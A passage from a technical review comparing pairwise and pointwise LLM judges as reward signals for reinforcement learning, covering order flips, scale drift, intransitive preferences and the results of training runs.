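Pairwise comparison therefore still had an advantage over pointwise scoring on ordinary pairs in 2026, but much of that advantage comes from judges using the scoring scale poorly. On deceptive pairs, scoring's advantage had nearly disappeared with GPT-4o. The newest judge tested on deceptive pairs is GPT-4.1, so those tests don't show whether current models are still easier to mislead when they compare answers than when they score them.

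### How labelled pairs differ from a training group

The people who labelled MT-Bench and LLMBar saw both answers together, as a model judge does in pairwise comparison. If people weight features differently in joint and separate evaluation, as Hsee and colleagues found, pairwise judges may agree with these labels partly because they share the format. Comparison's lead was small on iNews and disappeared for the academic papers, where the human judgments were ratings. This suggests that the format matters, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. A better test would collect both separate ratings and direct comparisons from people for the same answers.

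The labels can also be debatable. *REIFE* reports that annotators agreed on 95 per cent of the adversarial LLMBar pairs but only 81 per cent of the MT-Bench pairs. One prompt in *The Comparative Trap* asks for a witty headline that summarises an article linking spinach to intelligence. The human choice was "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?", while the judge preferred "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!" The paper counts this as an error, although the judge's choice arguably summarises the article better.

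Test sets also tend to leave out the pairs that people find hardest. *REIFE* excluded ties from MT-Bench and used only the InstruSum pairs on which all annotators agreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes close pairs, which are common among answers from a single policy. In Yagubyan's close pairs, the two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither difference was significant. Both judges still named winners when they compared the answers, which would not count as an error on a test set without human ties.

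Easy pairs make a judge look better than it will be in training. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5's scores put two answers of similar quality in the right order 67.6 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers raised this figure to 88.2 per cent, although the judge and its scores for the original answers were the same.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose one judge is right on 80 per cent of pairs and errs at random, while another is right on 90 per cent but always errs in favour of the longer answer. The second judge would score higher on any of these tests. Over many updates, though, the first judge's mistakes would largely cancel out, while the second's would teach the policy to write longer answers.

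Judges' accuracy at comparing answers also doesn't show which judge to use for scoring them, or the reverse. *RankJudge* ranked the same judges by how well they compared conversations and by how well they scored them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.81, so either one can be used to separate good judges from bad ones at the other task, but not to pick the best. The labels come from flaws planted in the conversations, so disputed human preferences can't explain the difference between the rankings.

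Choosing the best of several answers is closer to what happens in a training group. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measures recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves. With two answers, GPT-5 recovered 61.2 per cent by comparing and 21.1 per cent by scoring. But with four answers and every pair compared, scoring did better. GPT-5 recovered 79.8 per cent by scoring and 68.6 per cent by comparing, and GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2 and 12.3 per cent. These four-answer tests used only 40 prompts for GPT-5 and 100 for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5's scores had recovered just 21.0 per cent in a test of 5,000 prompts with four answers each, so the 40 prompts were probably unusual. The reversal needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

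## How stable judgments are when repeated, reordered or rescaled

A judge that often matches human choices can still change its verdict when two answers swap places, when its instructions list the grades in a different order, or when it scores the same answer again. J1, which Whitehouse and colleagues built at Meta, gives the closest comparison of the two protocols' stability, because its pairwise and pointwise judges started from the same Llama models and were trained on the same 22,000 pairs of answers.

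### Two judges from the same pairs

About 17,000 of the pairs are answers to chat requests and 5,000 are answers to mathematical problems. In the mathematical pairs, the worse answer reached a wrong result. For chat, a model wrote the worse answer in response to a slightly altered version of the request. The better answer in each pair is therefore known without human labels, and GRPO can train the judge by rewarding it for picking that answer.

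One version of the pairwise judge earned a reward only if it named the right winner with the answers in both orders. The pointwise judge only had to give the better answer the higher score. Scores could have one decimal place, and scores of 7.1 and 7.0 earned the same reward as scores of 9 and 2. The pointwise judge was prompted to describe an ideal answer and compare the real one with it before scoring.

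The main test, PPE Correctness, has 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions, in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. Each judge made two calls per pair. For the pairwise judges, "right" and "wrong" in the table mean right or wrong in both orders, and the last column covers the remaining pairs.

| Judge | Right (%) | Flip or tie (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
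| 8B pairwise, with consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 27.4 |
| 8B pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 | 36.8 |
| 70B pairwise, no consistency reward | 61.2 | 21.9 | 16.9 |
| 70B pointwise | 65.0 | 13.7 | 21.3 |

The pointwise judges are right more often by this strict measure, which is why Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that they do better, but they are also wrong more often. If a flip or a tie counts as half right, both 8B judges score about 58 per cent and both 70B judges about 72. With the same scoring on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs, the pointwise judge is 3 points ahead at 8B and 2 points behind at 70B. Training on the same pairs seems to have made the two judges about equally good at finding the better answer, and the protocol mostly changed what happened when they couldn't.

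Testing each pair in only one order would have hidden the flips. Before training, the 8B Llama model was right on 54.7 per cent of pairs in one order and 54.1 per cent in the other, but 44.1 per cent of its verdicts flipped when the order was swapped. The consistency reward lowered the trained judge's flip rate from 36.8 to 28.7 per cent, while its single-order accuracy fell slightly, from 59.2 to 58.4 per cent. Choosing between these two judges on single-order accuracy would therefore have favoured the less stable one.

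### Is a flip as bad as a tie?

If the developer runs both orders and gives each answer half a win when the verdicts disagree, the disagreement counts as a tie. The pair then gives no signal, so it doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction.

An unnoticed flip is worse. Suppose the 8B pairwise judge sees each pair once, in a random order. Half of the flipping pairs then produce a wrong verdict, which raises its errors from 27 to about 42 per cent of all pairs, and nothing marks the unreliable ones. The pointwise judge makes fewer errors, 37 per cent, and says nothing about another 9. On average the two send about the same net signal, since right verdicts exceed wrong ones by roughly 17 points in both cases, but the pairwise signal is noisier. (In a training group, a fixed order can cancel part of the bias behind the flips.)

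Flips are also useful to a developer who checks for them, because they show where the judge is unsure. The 70B pairwise judge was right 78 per cent of the time on pairs where its two verdicts agreed, while the pointwise judge was right 75 per cent of the time on pairs without a tie. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the pointwise judge decided more pairs. It could probably raise its accuracy by treating very small score differences as ties.

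Nor does a tie always waste an answer, since two tied answers can still differ from the rest of their group.

### Repeating the score

A pointwise judge may give the same answer different scores on different runs. The results above don't show this variation because they come from greedy decoding, in which the judge always writes its most probable next token. Whitehouse and colleagues also let the judges vary their reasoning, sampled 32 scores for each answer and compared the averages. The 8B pointwise judge improved from 53.8 to 60.7 per cent and the 70B judge from 65.0 to 74.8.

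Taking the majority of 32 verdicts helped the pairwise judges less than averaging scores helped the pointwise judges. With each pair shown in a single order, the 8B pairwise judge went from 59.2 to 61.9 per cent and the 70B from 72.9 to 73.7. Much of the difference in gains comes from ties, which earn no credit in the pointwise figures and which averaging breaks. The 70B pointwise judge would have scored about 72 per cent without averaging if ties had earned half credit, so averaging added perhaps 3 points beyond the gain from breaking ties at random.

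The gain from averaging varied a lot by task. On a set of programming problems, averaging raised the 70B pointwise judge from 60.7 to 81.9 per cent, while repeated verdicts raised the pairwise judge only from 66.0 to 66.5. On human preferences between chat answers, the pointwise judge rose from 50.6 to 65.1 per cent but stayed slightly behind the pairwise judge's 67.0. These results suggest that a single printed score poorly reflects the judge's ability to assess an answer.

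The 8B pairwise judge that scores both answers gave better and worse answers more widely separated scores than the pointwise judge did, though its scores clustered around a few values. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute the wider gaps to the direct contrast between the answers. Because GRPO rescales the rewards, a wider gap is useful only if the noise doesn't grow with it. This judge was barely more accurate than the one that only picked a winner (59.7 against 59.2 per cent).

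A later paper, *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026), builds repetition into the judge's training. The judge scores the better and worse answers four times each. A score for the better answer earns +1 if it is above the mean of the worse answer's scores, and −1 otherwise. A score for the worse answer earns +1 if it is below the better answer's mean. Suppose the better answer gets 8, 7.5, 7 and 6, and the worse one gets 7, 6.5, 6 and 5.5, with a mean of 6.25. Only the better answer's 6 fails to earn +1. Where people had marked one answer as much better, its scores had to exceed the other answer's mean by a full point.

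Song and colleagues also tried a reward that kept growing with the gap between the scores. The judge's scores then moved towards the ends of the scale until training collapsed, which is another reason not to treat a wide spread of scores as a good sign in itself.

Their 32B judge tied on an average of 8.2 per cent of pairs when it scored each answer once, 2.3 per cent when two scores were averaged and 0.47 per cent with eight. Its accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 77.2 per cent with one score to 81.4 per cent with eight. Ties counted as half correct in this test, so the drop in ties could explain less than 4 points of that 4.2-point gain, even if every broken tie was resolved correctly. Averaging must also have corrected some pairs that the judge had put in the wrong order.

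With a single score per answer, this judge averaged 77.1 per cent on two benchmarks, close to the 77.7 per cent of a pairwise judge trained on the same data. The pairwise judge was 4.7 points better on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and resistance to the influence of style, but 3.5 points worse on JudgeBench. In a smaller experiment with equal sampling during training, the pairwise judge led by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

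### Scores that move with the instructions

Training a judge on pairs doesn't fix the level of its scores, and judges without such training don't have a firm scale either. When researchers at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group were evaluating a financial adviser chatbot, they added one example of a four-point answer to the judge's prompt, and the scores of unrelated answers changed. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with a controlled test of scale drift.

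Their standard prompt describes the scores from 1 to 5 in ascending order. They changed one part of it at a time and kept the answers the same. Some versions list the descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, others replace the digits with letters or Roman numerals, and another adds a reference answer labelled as a 5. The table gives the percentage of 2,780 answers whose score changed.

| Judge | Descending order | Random order | Letter grades | Roman numerals | Reference answer |
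|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |

Most changes were one point. The judges ran at temperature 0, which should leave little random variation. But there is no count of how many scores changed when the same prompt was run twice, so some of these changes may be noise.

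GRPO training largely removes a shift that a whole group of scores shares, but not noise in individual scores. Li, Dou and colleagues found that reordering or relabelling the scores hardly changed their overall distribution, except with Qwen3-8B, so rises and falls must have largely offset each other. This looks more like noise in individual scores than a shift in the scale.

The changes did little harm to accuracy overall. GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.57 under the standard prompt and at between 0.56 and 0.59 under the four rewordings. So a fair share of its scores could have come out differently without making the judge better or worse. The paper recommends unconventional formats such as descending order, but the gains are small and vary by judge.

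Adding a reference answer changed the most scores and also improved accuracy for most judges, so a changed score isn't always a worse one. When the reference was marked as a 1, 2, 3 or 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give other answers scores close to that mark. A reference with the top mark didn't have this effect and led to some of the best agreement with people.

Judges also differ in how they use the scale. Under the standard prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers, while GPT-4o and Mistral-Small gave a 4 most often. A developer who relies on raw scores would have to recalibrate after changing judges.

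*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) explains why reordering the score descriptions matters. A judge given a list of described scores is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and it can favour an option because of its place in the list. Tests with six judges and four datasets found this bias, which varied by model. They also found a separate effect from the order of the criteria when a prompt has several. Pointwise scoring therefore avoids order effects between answers but can still be affected by the order of the scores and criteria in the prompt. The study measures the bias in score position by rotating the scores through every position in the list. A developer could average scores over the same rotations, though this would take extra calls.

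### When a judge's scores and comparisons disagree

A judge can rank the same answers differently when it scores them than when it compares them, which suggests that scores and comparisons don't measure the same thing. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had GPT-3.5 score answers from a small model, Alpaca-7B, on a scale of 1 to 7 and also compare them in pairs. The scores and comparisons disagreed on 59.4 per cent of 42,000 pairs. When people judged the answers, the two disagreed on 58 per cent of 500 pairs.

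These figures overstate the conflict between the two methods because of how ties were counted. Each method could favour either answer or call a tie, and a tie under one with a winner under the other counted as a disagreement. GPT-3.5 gave most answers a 5 or a 6, so equal scores must have been common, and the researchers also recorded a verdict flip as a tie. Even so, two unrelated judgments with three equally likely results would disagree 67 per cent of the time, and the two methods disagreed only a little less often than this rough baseline. They tended to disagree on pairs whose answers people saw as close in quality.

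Some of the human disagreements arose because people gave higher ratings to answers dense with information when they saw them alone, but preferred the more accurate answer when they saw two. The evaluability hypothesis predicts this if density is easy to judge alone and accuracy is hard. The result contrasts with Tripathi and colleagues' experiments, where comparison drew judges towards style.

Ratings and comparisons also disagreed when people used them to evaluate finished systems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to choose the best of several answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference, the system that used comparisons improved on the base model by 11.2 points and the one that used ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the system that used comparisons improved by 4 points and the one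 that used ratings by 5. A test that uses the same protocol as the reward may therefore make the system look better than it is.

Finer scores reduce conflicts between scoring and comparison but don't eliminate them. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured conflicts on 10,800 pairs, again including cases where one protocol gave a tie and the other named a winner. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the protocols conflicted on 23.3 per cent of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and 28.0 per cent for GPT-4o. Expected scores on a 100-point scale lowered these rates to 14.9 and 22.6 per cent. Expected scores seldom tie, so most of the remaining conflicts must have been opposite preferences or pairs on which the comparison named no winner, including those where the verdict flipped when the order was swapped.

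The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B did far worse. It conflicted on 58.8 per cent of pairs, about twice the rate of Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same architecture. Wang, Song and colleagues suspect that training on mathematical reasoning had damaged the DeepSeek model's ability to judge. This result comes from one small model, though, and J1 shows that a model can learn to reason specifically about judging.

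The finer scores also made somewhat better training labels. The researchers used them to pick preferred and rejected answers for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on such pairs without a separate reward model. Llama-3.1-8B trained on these labels won 24.2 per cent of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 20.9 per cent when the labels came from the five-point scale. The length-adjusted figures were 20.5 and 19.1 per cent.

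### How often comparisons form a cycle

Comparisons can also conflict with each other. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took answers from three models at a time and counted the requests on which the judge's preferences broke transitivity, for example by favouring A over B, B over C and C over A. They averaged both orders, with two calls for each. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0 per cent of requests when the three models differed clearly in ability and on 8.5 per cent when they were similar.

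GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21 to 23 per cent of requests, whichever models it compared. This is close to chance, since deciding three comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time. Order effects caused some of the inconsistency, but not all of it.

Tripathi and colleagues found similar rates on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers from many models. Llama-3-8B's preferences were intransitive in 10.8 per cent of samples and Llama-3-70B's in 7.6 per cent. Having the judges rank three answers at once didn't solve the problem, because replacing one answer reversed the order of the other two in 7 to 17 per cent of samples. Reversals were more common when the replaced answer came first.

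Rates per triple understate how often a training group is affected. Eight answers contain 56 triples, so at GPT-4-Turbo's rate for similar models, an average group would have four or five inconsistent triples. Gupta and Kumar show the same contrast for summaries in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*. The overall violation rate was only 0.8 to 4.1 per cent, but 33 to 67 per cent of documents had at least one cycle.

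Some counts of transitivity violations include cases that needn't be mistakes. Wang, Song and colleagues found violations in 11.7 per cent of sets of four answers and 24.3 per cent of sets of five when GPT-4o was the judge. Most violations across their judges involved ties, where A tied with B and B with C, but A didn't tie with C. A sensible judge that notices only differences above 0.15 could produce this result, because answers worth 7.0, 6.9 and 6.8 would tie in neighbouring pairs while the first still beat the third. Combining the judge's probabilities from both orders of each pair lowered GPT-4o's violation rates to 2.8 and 6.0 per cent and raised its agreement with the reference verdicts from 78.7 to 81.5 per cent.

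Counting cycles can also make one error look like many. Suppose a judge ranks eight answers perfectly except that it prefers the worst to the best. That single verdict creates six cycles, one with each answer in between. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) therefore counts the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. In this example the count is one, which is closer to how much the rewards need correcting.

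## Training runs that compare the two kinds of reward

Six papers from 2026 vary how a judge's assessments become rewards and then measure the trained policy. Policies trained on comparisons usually do better than those trained on scores. Their lead is large when the final test is also a pairwise comparison, and smaller when the test scores each answer separately or has an answer key.

### Win counts and anchors

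Wang and colleagues trained a scalar reward model and a generative judge on the same 40,500 human preferences. The generative judge, which reasons about two answers before naming a winner, was clearly better at picking the preferred answer in labelled pairs. But when its preference probability served as the reward, the trained policy was hardly better than one trained with the scalar model. Their method, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), is meant to produce a more useful reward from the same verdicts.

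In the first version, the judge compares every pair among eight sampled answers, and an answer's reward is 0.1 times the number of answers it beats. Optionally, the judge compares each pair eight times, and the majority verdict stands. The votes also determine how to repair cycles. Suppose A beats B by 8 votes to 0, B beats C by 7 to 1, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The repair accepts verdicts from most to least lopsided, rejecting any that contradicts the order so far. Here it rejects the 5–3 verdict, and the ranking is A, B, C. Leaving out the repair lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. The repaired ranking has no ties, so the best of eight answers always earns 0.7 and the worst always earns 0, even if all eight are equally good.

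In the second version, the judge compares each answer with eight anchors, and the reward is 0.1 times the number of anchors beaten.

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 7,500 open-ended prompts. The table gives its results with 8-billion-parameter judges when the policy reasons before it answers. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a model judge prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer. WildBench, a set of 1,024 requests from real users, scores each answer separately. MATH-500 and MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, have answer keys.

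| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | 55.4 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 52.7 |
| Preference probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 51.4 |
| Win counts | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 55.1 |
| Anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 55.4 |
| Anchors with voting | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 56.9 |

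Only the scalar reward model is a pointwise judge, because the preference probability also comes from a comparison with a reference answer. So a good part of the improvement comes from using comparisons differently rather than from replacing scores with comparisons. Apart from its protocol, the scalar model also differs from the generative judge because it was trained without the written explanations that came with the human preferences and does no reasoning before it scores.

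Extra computation could explain some of the gain too, since rankings need many more judge calls than a single comparison. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave the preference-probability method as many calls as the ranking methods, using 3-billion-parameter judges. With majority voting, it scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2, behind win counts (36.4) and anchors (35.8). On MATH-500, however, it scored 45.2, which is two problems out of 500 behind win counts (45.6) and six behind anchors (46.4).

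### Knockout tournaments

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips and write research reports using tools such as map and web search. They argue that scores stop being useful as a model improves, because its attempts become more alike. When they repeatedly scored a set of attempts at one prompt, the noise in the scores was about as large as the differences between the attempts. But comparing every pair takes a lot of compute when each answer is long.

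ArenaRL ranks the attempts with a seeded knockout tournament. The judge, Qwen3-Max, reads two attempts, including the reasoning and tool calls, and scores both. It does this in both orders, and ArenaRL adds up each attempt's scores. One attempt in each group, produced by greedy decoding, serves as an anchor. Comparing the other attempts with the anchor gives a rough ranking, which is used to pair the top seed with the bottom seed, and so on. An attempt's final rank depends on how far it gets, with average scores separating attempts that lose in the same round. ArenaRL then converts the ranks into evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0.

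The seeding keeps the two best attempts from meeting in the first round. In a random draw of eight, they meet there one time in seven, and the loser is eliminated in the same round as the worst attempts. With eight attempts per prompt, comparing all 28 pairs produced a policy that beat the reference answers on 32.9 per cent of travel tasks. The seeded knockout reached 32.5 per cent with 14 comparisons. A double-elimination tournament with random seeds also used 14 comparisons and reached 30.2 per cent, while comparing attempts only with the anchor reached 27.8 per cent.

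The main ArenaRL run used 16 attempts per prompt and reached 41.8 per cent. GRPO with pointwise scores from the same judge reached 16.4 per cent, the same as before training. A related algorithm, GSPO, reached 17.2 per cent. On research reports, ArenaRL won 64.3 per cent of comparisons with the reference answers, while GRPO and GSPO each won 25.2 per cent.

These gaps are too large to attribute to comparison alone. The scoring judge saw only the final answer, while the comparing judge also saw the reasoning and tool calls, so it could reward good research habits directly. The research win rates also exclude attempts that failed to produce a valid answer, mostly because the text exceeded the model's context window. Much of the practical difference is that ArenaRL's policy learned to finish its reports. It produced a valid answer 99 per cent of the time, while the policies trained on scores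 did so 17 and 21 per cent of the time, down from 32 per cent before reinforcement learning.

A small ArenaRL run used two attempts per prompt. Gao and colleagues pointed out that in a group of two, a comparison and a pair of unequal scores give the same advantages if they favour the same attempt. The run still reached 20.8 per cent, so the comparing judge probably picked the better attempt more often than the scoring judge, whether because it saw both attempts or because it saw more of each.

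*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler tournament to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, has five to seven criteria for each prompt. Eight reports are paired at random, and the judge picks a winner from each pair. Each winner gets a point and advances to the next round. The tournament can then be repeated with a new draw, and the points add up across draws. In another version, the judge picks two winners from each group of four.

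One knockout draw gives the eight reports 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points. After GRPO's normalisation, the winner's advantage is +2.02 and each first-round loser's is −0.83. Even with a judge that never errs, the second-best report would get −0.83 one time in seven, because it would meet the best report in the first round. Averaging over more draws reduces this effect but takes more judge calls.

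The table gives overall scores on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of research tasks. The untrained policy scored 32.13. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that normalises each criterion's scores within the group before combining them.

| Reward | First epoch | Second epoch |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score, GRPO | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Scores by criterion, GRPO | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Scores by criterion, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
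| Win rates from all pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Tournaments, mean of ten settings | 47.15 | 51.81 |
| Best tournament setting | 52.28 | 55.09 |

The paper emphasises its best tournament result, which is the best of ten settings compared with a single run of each alternative. After the second epoch, the ten settings averaged only about 1 point more than GDPO, and four of them scored below it. The scores also varied erratically with the number of draws. With groups of four, the second-epoch score was 53.64 with two draws, 46.04 with three and 55.09 with eight. There is no obvious reason for three draws to be so much worse than two, so single runs can probably differ by several points through chance. Small differences in the other papers therefore call for caution too.

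Tournaments were faster than comparing all pairs but much slower than scoring. The first epoch took 11.5 hours on average with scores, 67.8 hours with a three-draw tournament and 88.6 hours with all pairs. A one-draw tournament took 59.7 hours, even though it needs seven calls per prompt, one fewer than scoring eight reports once each. Part of the delay is probably because each call has to process two long reports and each round has to wait for the one before.

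### One method with both kinds of judgment

The experiments so far change several other things besides whether the judge compares answers or scores them one at a time. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to changing only that. It trains Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts, each with three to five criteria. For each prompt, the judge compares every pair of eight answers on each criterion and names a winner or a tie. The win rates form a matrix with one row per answer and one column per criterion.

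The method then weights the criteria. A criterion counts for more if it separates the answers well and doesn't duplicate another criterion, though its importance to the request, fixed in advance, also matters. The highest weighted value in each column makes up an imaginary best answer, and the lowest makes up an imaginary worst one. The quality reward is

r = D₋ / (D₊ + D₋)

where D₊ is the answer's distance from the imaginary best and D₋ is its distance from the imaginary worst. An answer that is best on every criterion gets 1.

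In the control run, the judge scored each answer separately on each criterion, and those scores filled the matrix, while the rest of the method stayed the same. The policy averaged 57.86 over four benchmarks when trained on scores and 63.02 when trained on comparisons, a difference of 5.16 points. Ordinary GRPO with one overall score per answer averaged 54.77, so the method improved on it by about 3 points even without comparisons.

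The extra points required much more computation. With comparisons, the judge made 112 calls per group and processed 2 billion tokens during training, whereas ordinary pointwise scoring took 8 calls per group and 0.07 billion tokens. Judging all criteria in one call reduced the comparison figures to 28 calls per group and 0.52 billion tokens, and the average fell only slightly, to 62.23.

### Ranking answers or seeing them together

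Replacing scores with win rates changes two things at once. The judge sees two answers together, and the reward depends mainly on how the answers rank, not on how much better one is than another. A developer could make the second change without the first by scoring each answer separately and then ranking the scores.

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, did this with an ordinary scalar reward model. Their argument is that such a model learns from comparisons, so its ordering of answers is more trustworthy than the distances between its scores. If answer i has rank ρᵢ in a group of G, its advantage is

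Aᵢ = 2 − 4(ρᵢ − 1) / (G − 1)

GOPO gives eight ranked answers the values 2, 1.43, 0.86, 0.29 and their negatives, whatever their scores were. On summaries and chat, policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters got higher rewards with GOPO than with GRPO, and a model judge preferred their answers at most stages of training. On the summarising task, the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with GOPO had matched GRPO's final validation reward by step 100, and it won 52 per cent of comparisons with the final GRPO policy.

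GOPO's faster progress may come partly from larger updates. For G answers, the mean square of its advantages is 4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)), or 1.71 for eight answers, while GRPO's is 1. Choi and colleagues derive this result and also find that GOPO's policies move away from the starting model faster than GRPO's. Comparing the two methods at the same distance from the starting model would be fairer than at the same step.

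Niu, He and colleagues (2026) tested both ranked scores and joint viewing in *From Absolute to Relative*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and measured it on WritingBench, which scores each answer separately. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 70.90.

| Judge | Scores as rewards | Ranks as rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, scores one answer at a time | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM, scores one answer at a time | 73.12 | 74.71 |
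| Ranking model, orders four answers at a time | – | 81.33 |

Ranking the same scores added 0.8 and 1.6 points. Switching to a judge that saw four answers together added about 7 more. That gain can't be an artefact of a pairwise test, but it can't all be credited to seeing the answers together, because the judge also had its own training data, built from ranked answers by models of different sizes.

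Showing the judge several answers together made almost no difference on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 31.3 per cent on seven sets of problems when GRPO rewarded only correctness. Adding ranked scores raised the average to 31.9 per cent, and adding the ranking model instead raised it to 32.1. Both methods ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, so the judge could only affect the order among correct answers and among incorrect ones.

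Shen and colleagues reran several of these methods with the same policy, judge and prompts as in their own experiment, so the effects of the two changes can be separated. The last two columns below average the benchmarks that compare answers (AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard) separately from those that score them (WildBench and WritingBench).

| Reward | All four benchmarks | Two that compare | Two that score |
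|---|---|---|---|
| Scores (GRPO) | 54.8 | 48.5 | 61.1 |
| Ranked scores (GOPO) | 53.5 | 47.1 | 60.0 |
| Scores in MatrixReward | 57.9 | 54.6 | 61.1 |
| Tournament-GRPO | 57.8 | 55.1 | 60.5 |
| ArenaRL, all pairs | 58.6 | 55.4 | 61.8 |
| Win rates (RRC) | 61.8 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Ranked win rates | 61.5 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| Comparisons in MatrixReward | 63.0 | 63.3 | 62.7 |

Ranking the scores lowered the average by about 1 point, and ranking the win rates barely changed it. Replacing scores with win rates raised it by 7 points. Having the judge view answers together therefore seems to account for nearly all of the gain. The comparison between GRPO and GOPO is imperfect because GRPO used one overall score per answer and GOPO used the sum of scores on separate criteria. A generative judge also gives tied scores more often than a scalar model does, so ranking its scores separates fewer answers.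 This may be why GOPO did worse here than in its own paper.

The reruns also conflict with Yang and colleagues' results on tournaments. Their best tournaments beat the all-pairs method by 4 to 6 points, but in the reruns the all-pairs method beat Tournament-GRPO by 4 points. The tasks differ, and Shen and colleagues may have used a different number of draws.

### When the final test is also a comparison

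The gains in these reruns are much smaller on benchmarks that score each answer separately. RRC's win rates were 13.3 points higher than GRPO's on the benchmarks that compare answers, but only 0.7 points higher on those that score them. Within MatrixReward, changing from scores to comparisons added 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, but only 1.4 on WildBench and 1.9 on WritingBench.

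One would expect this if the policies had partly learned what wins comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues found that a confident tone or dense wording could change the result of a comparison while leaving most pointwise scores unchanged. A policy rewarded through comparisons might learn to write that way, which would then also raise its results on a pairwise benchmark. This is more likely in Shen and colleagues' experiments because they used the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as both the training judge and the evaluator. Bansal and colleagues had seen a similar effect with human evaluators.

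A smaller gain on scoring benchmarks is not enough to show that a larger gain in win rate is spurious, because win rates can respond more strongly than scores to the same improvement. If a policy's answers improve by half a standard deviation of the noise in a comparison, its win rate against a previously equal opponent rises from 50 to 69 per cent. A scoring judge that gives most answers a 7 or an 8 might give the improved answers almost the same scores.

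But greater sensitivity should not change which policy is ahead. Tournament-GRPO led GRPO by 6.6 points on the benchmarks that compare answers and trailed it by about half a point on the ones that score them, though that deficit could be noise. The contrast was larger with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, where training on win rates beat GRPO by 68.5 to 37.2 on AlpacaEval 2 but only by 52.3 to 51.5 on WildBench. Sensitivity seems unlikely to explain all of that contrast.

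Other experiments also found gains on benchmarks that score answers. With win counts, Wang and colleagues improved on the scalar model by 6.8 points on WildBench, more than the 5.5 points they gained on AlpacaEval 2. They used different models for evaluation and for judging during training, but they chose each run's final checkpoint by its win rate against GPT-4o's answers, which may have helped the policies trained on comparisons. ArenaRL averaged 80.3 on three writing benchmarks of this kind, compared with 73.6 for GRPO. Yang and colleagues' tournaments kept their lead after the first epoch when a judge not used in training did the scoring.

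### Answer keys and human raters

Style can't raise a policy's score on a benchmark with an answer key. On MATH-500, the policy trained with RRC's win counts solved 46.4 per cent of the problems and the one trained with the scalar reward model solved 42.0 per cent, a difference of 22 problems. On MMLU-Redux, the policy scored 55.4 before reinforcement learning, 52.7 after training with the scalar model and 55.1 after training with win counts. Comparison seems to have prevented a loss there without raising the score, and only the versions with voting clearly improved on the starting point.

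The results for a second policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with 3-billion-parameter judges, are more mixed:

| Reward | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 45.6 | 60.3 |
| Scalar reward model | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| Preference probability | 48.8 | 56.4 |
| Win counts | 48.0 | 58.4 |
| Anchors | 51.8 | 62.6 |

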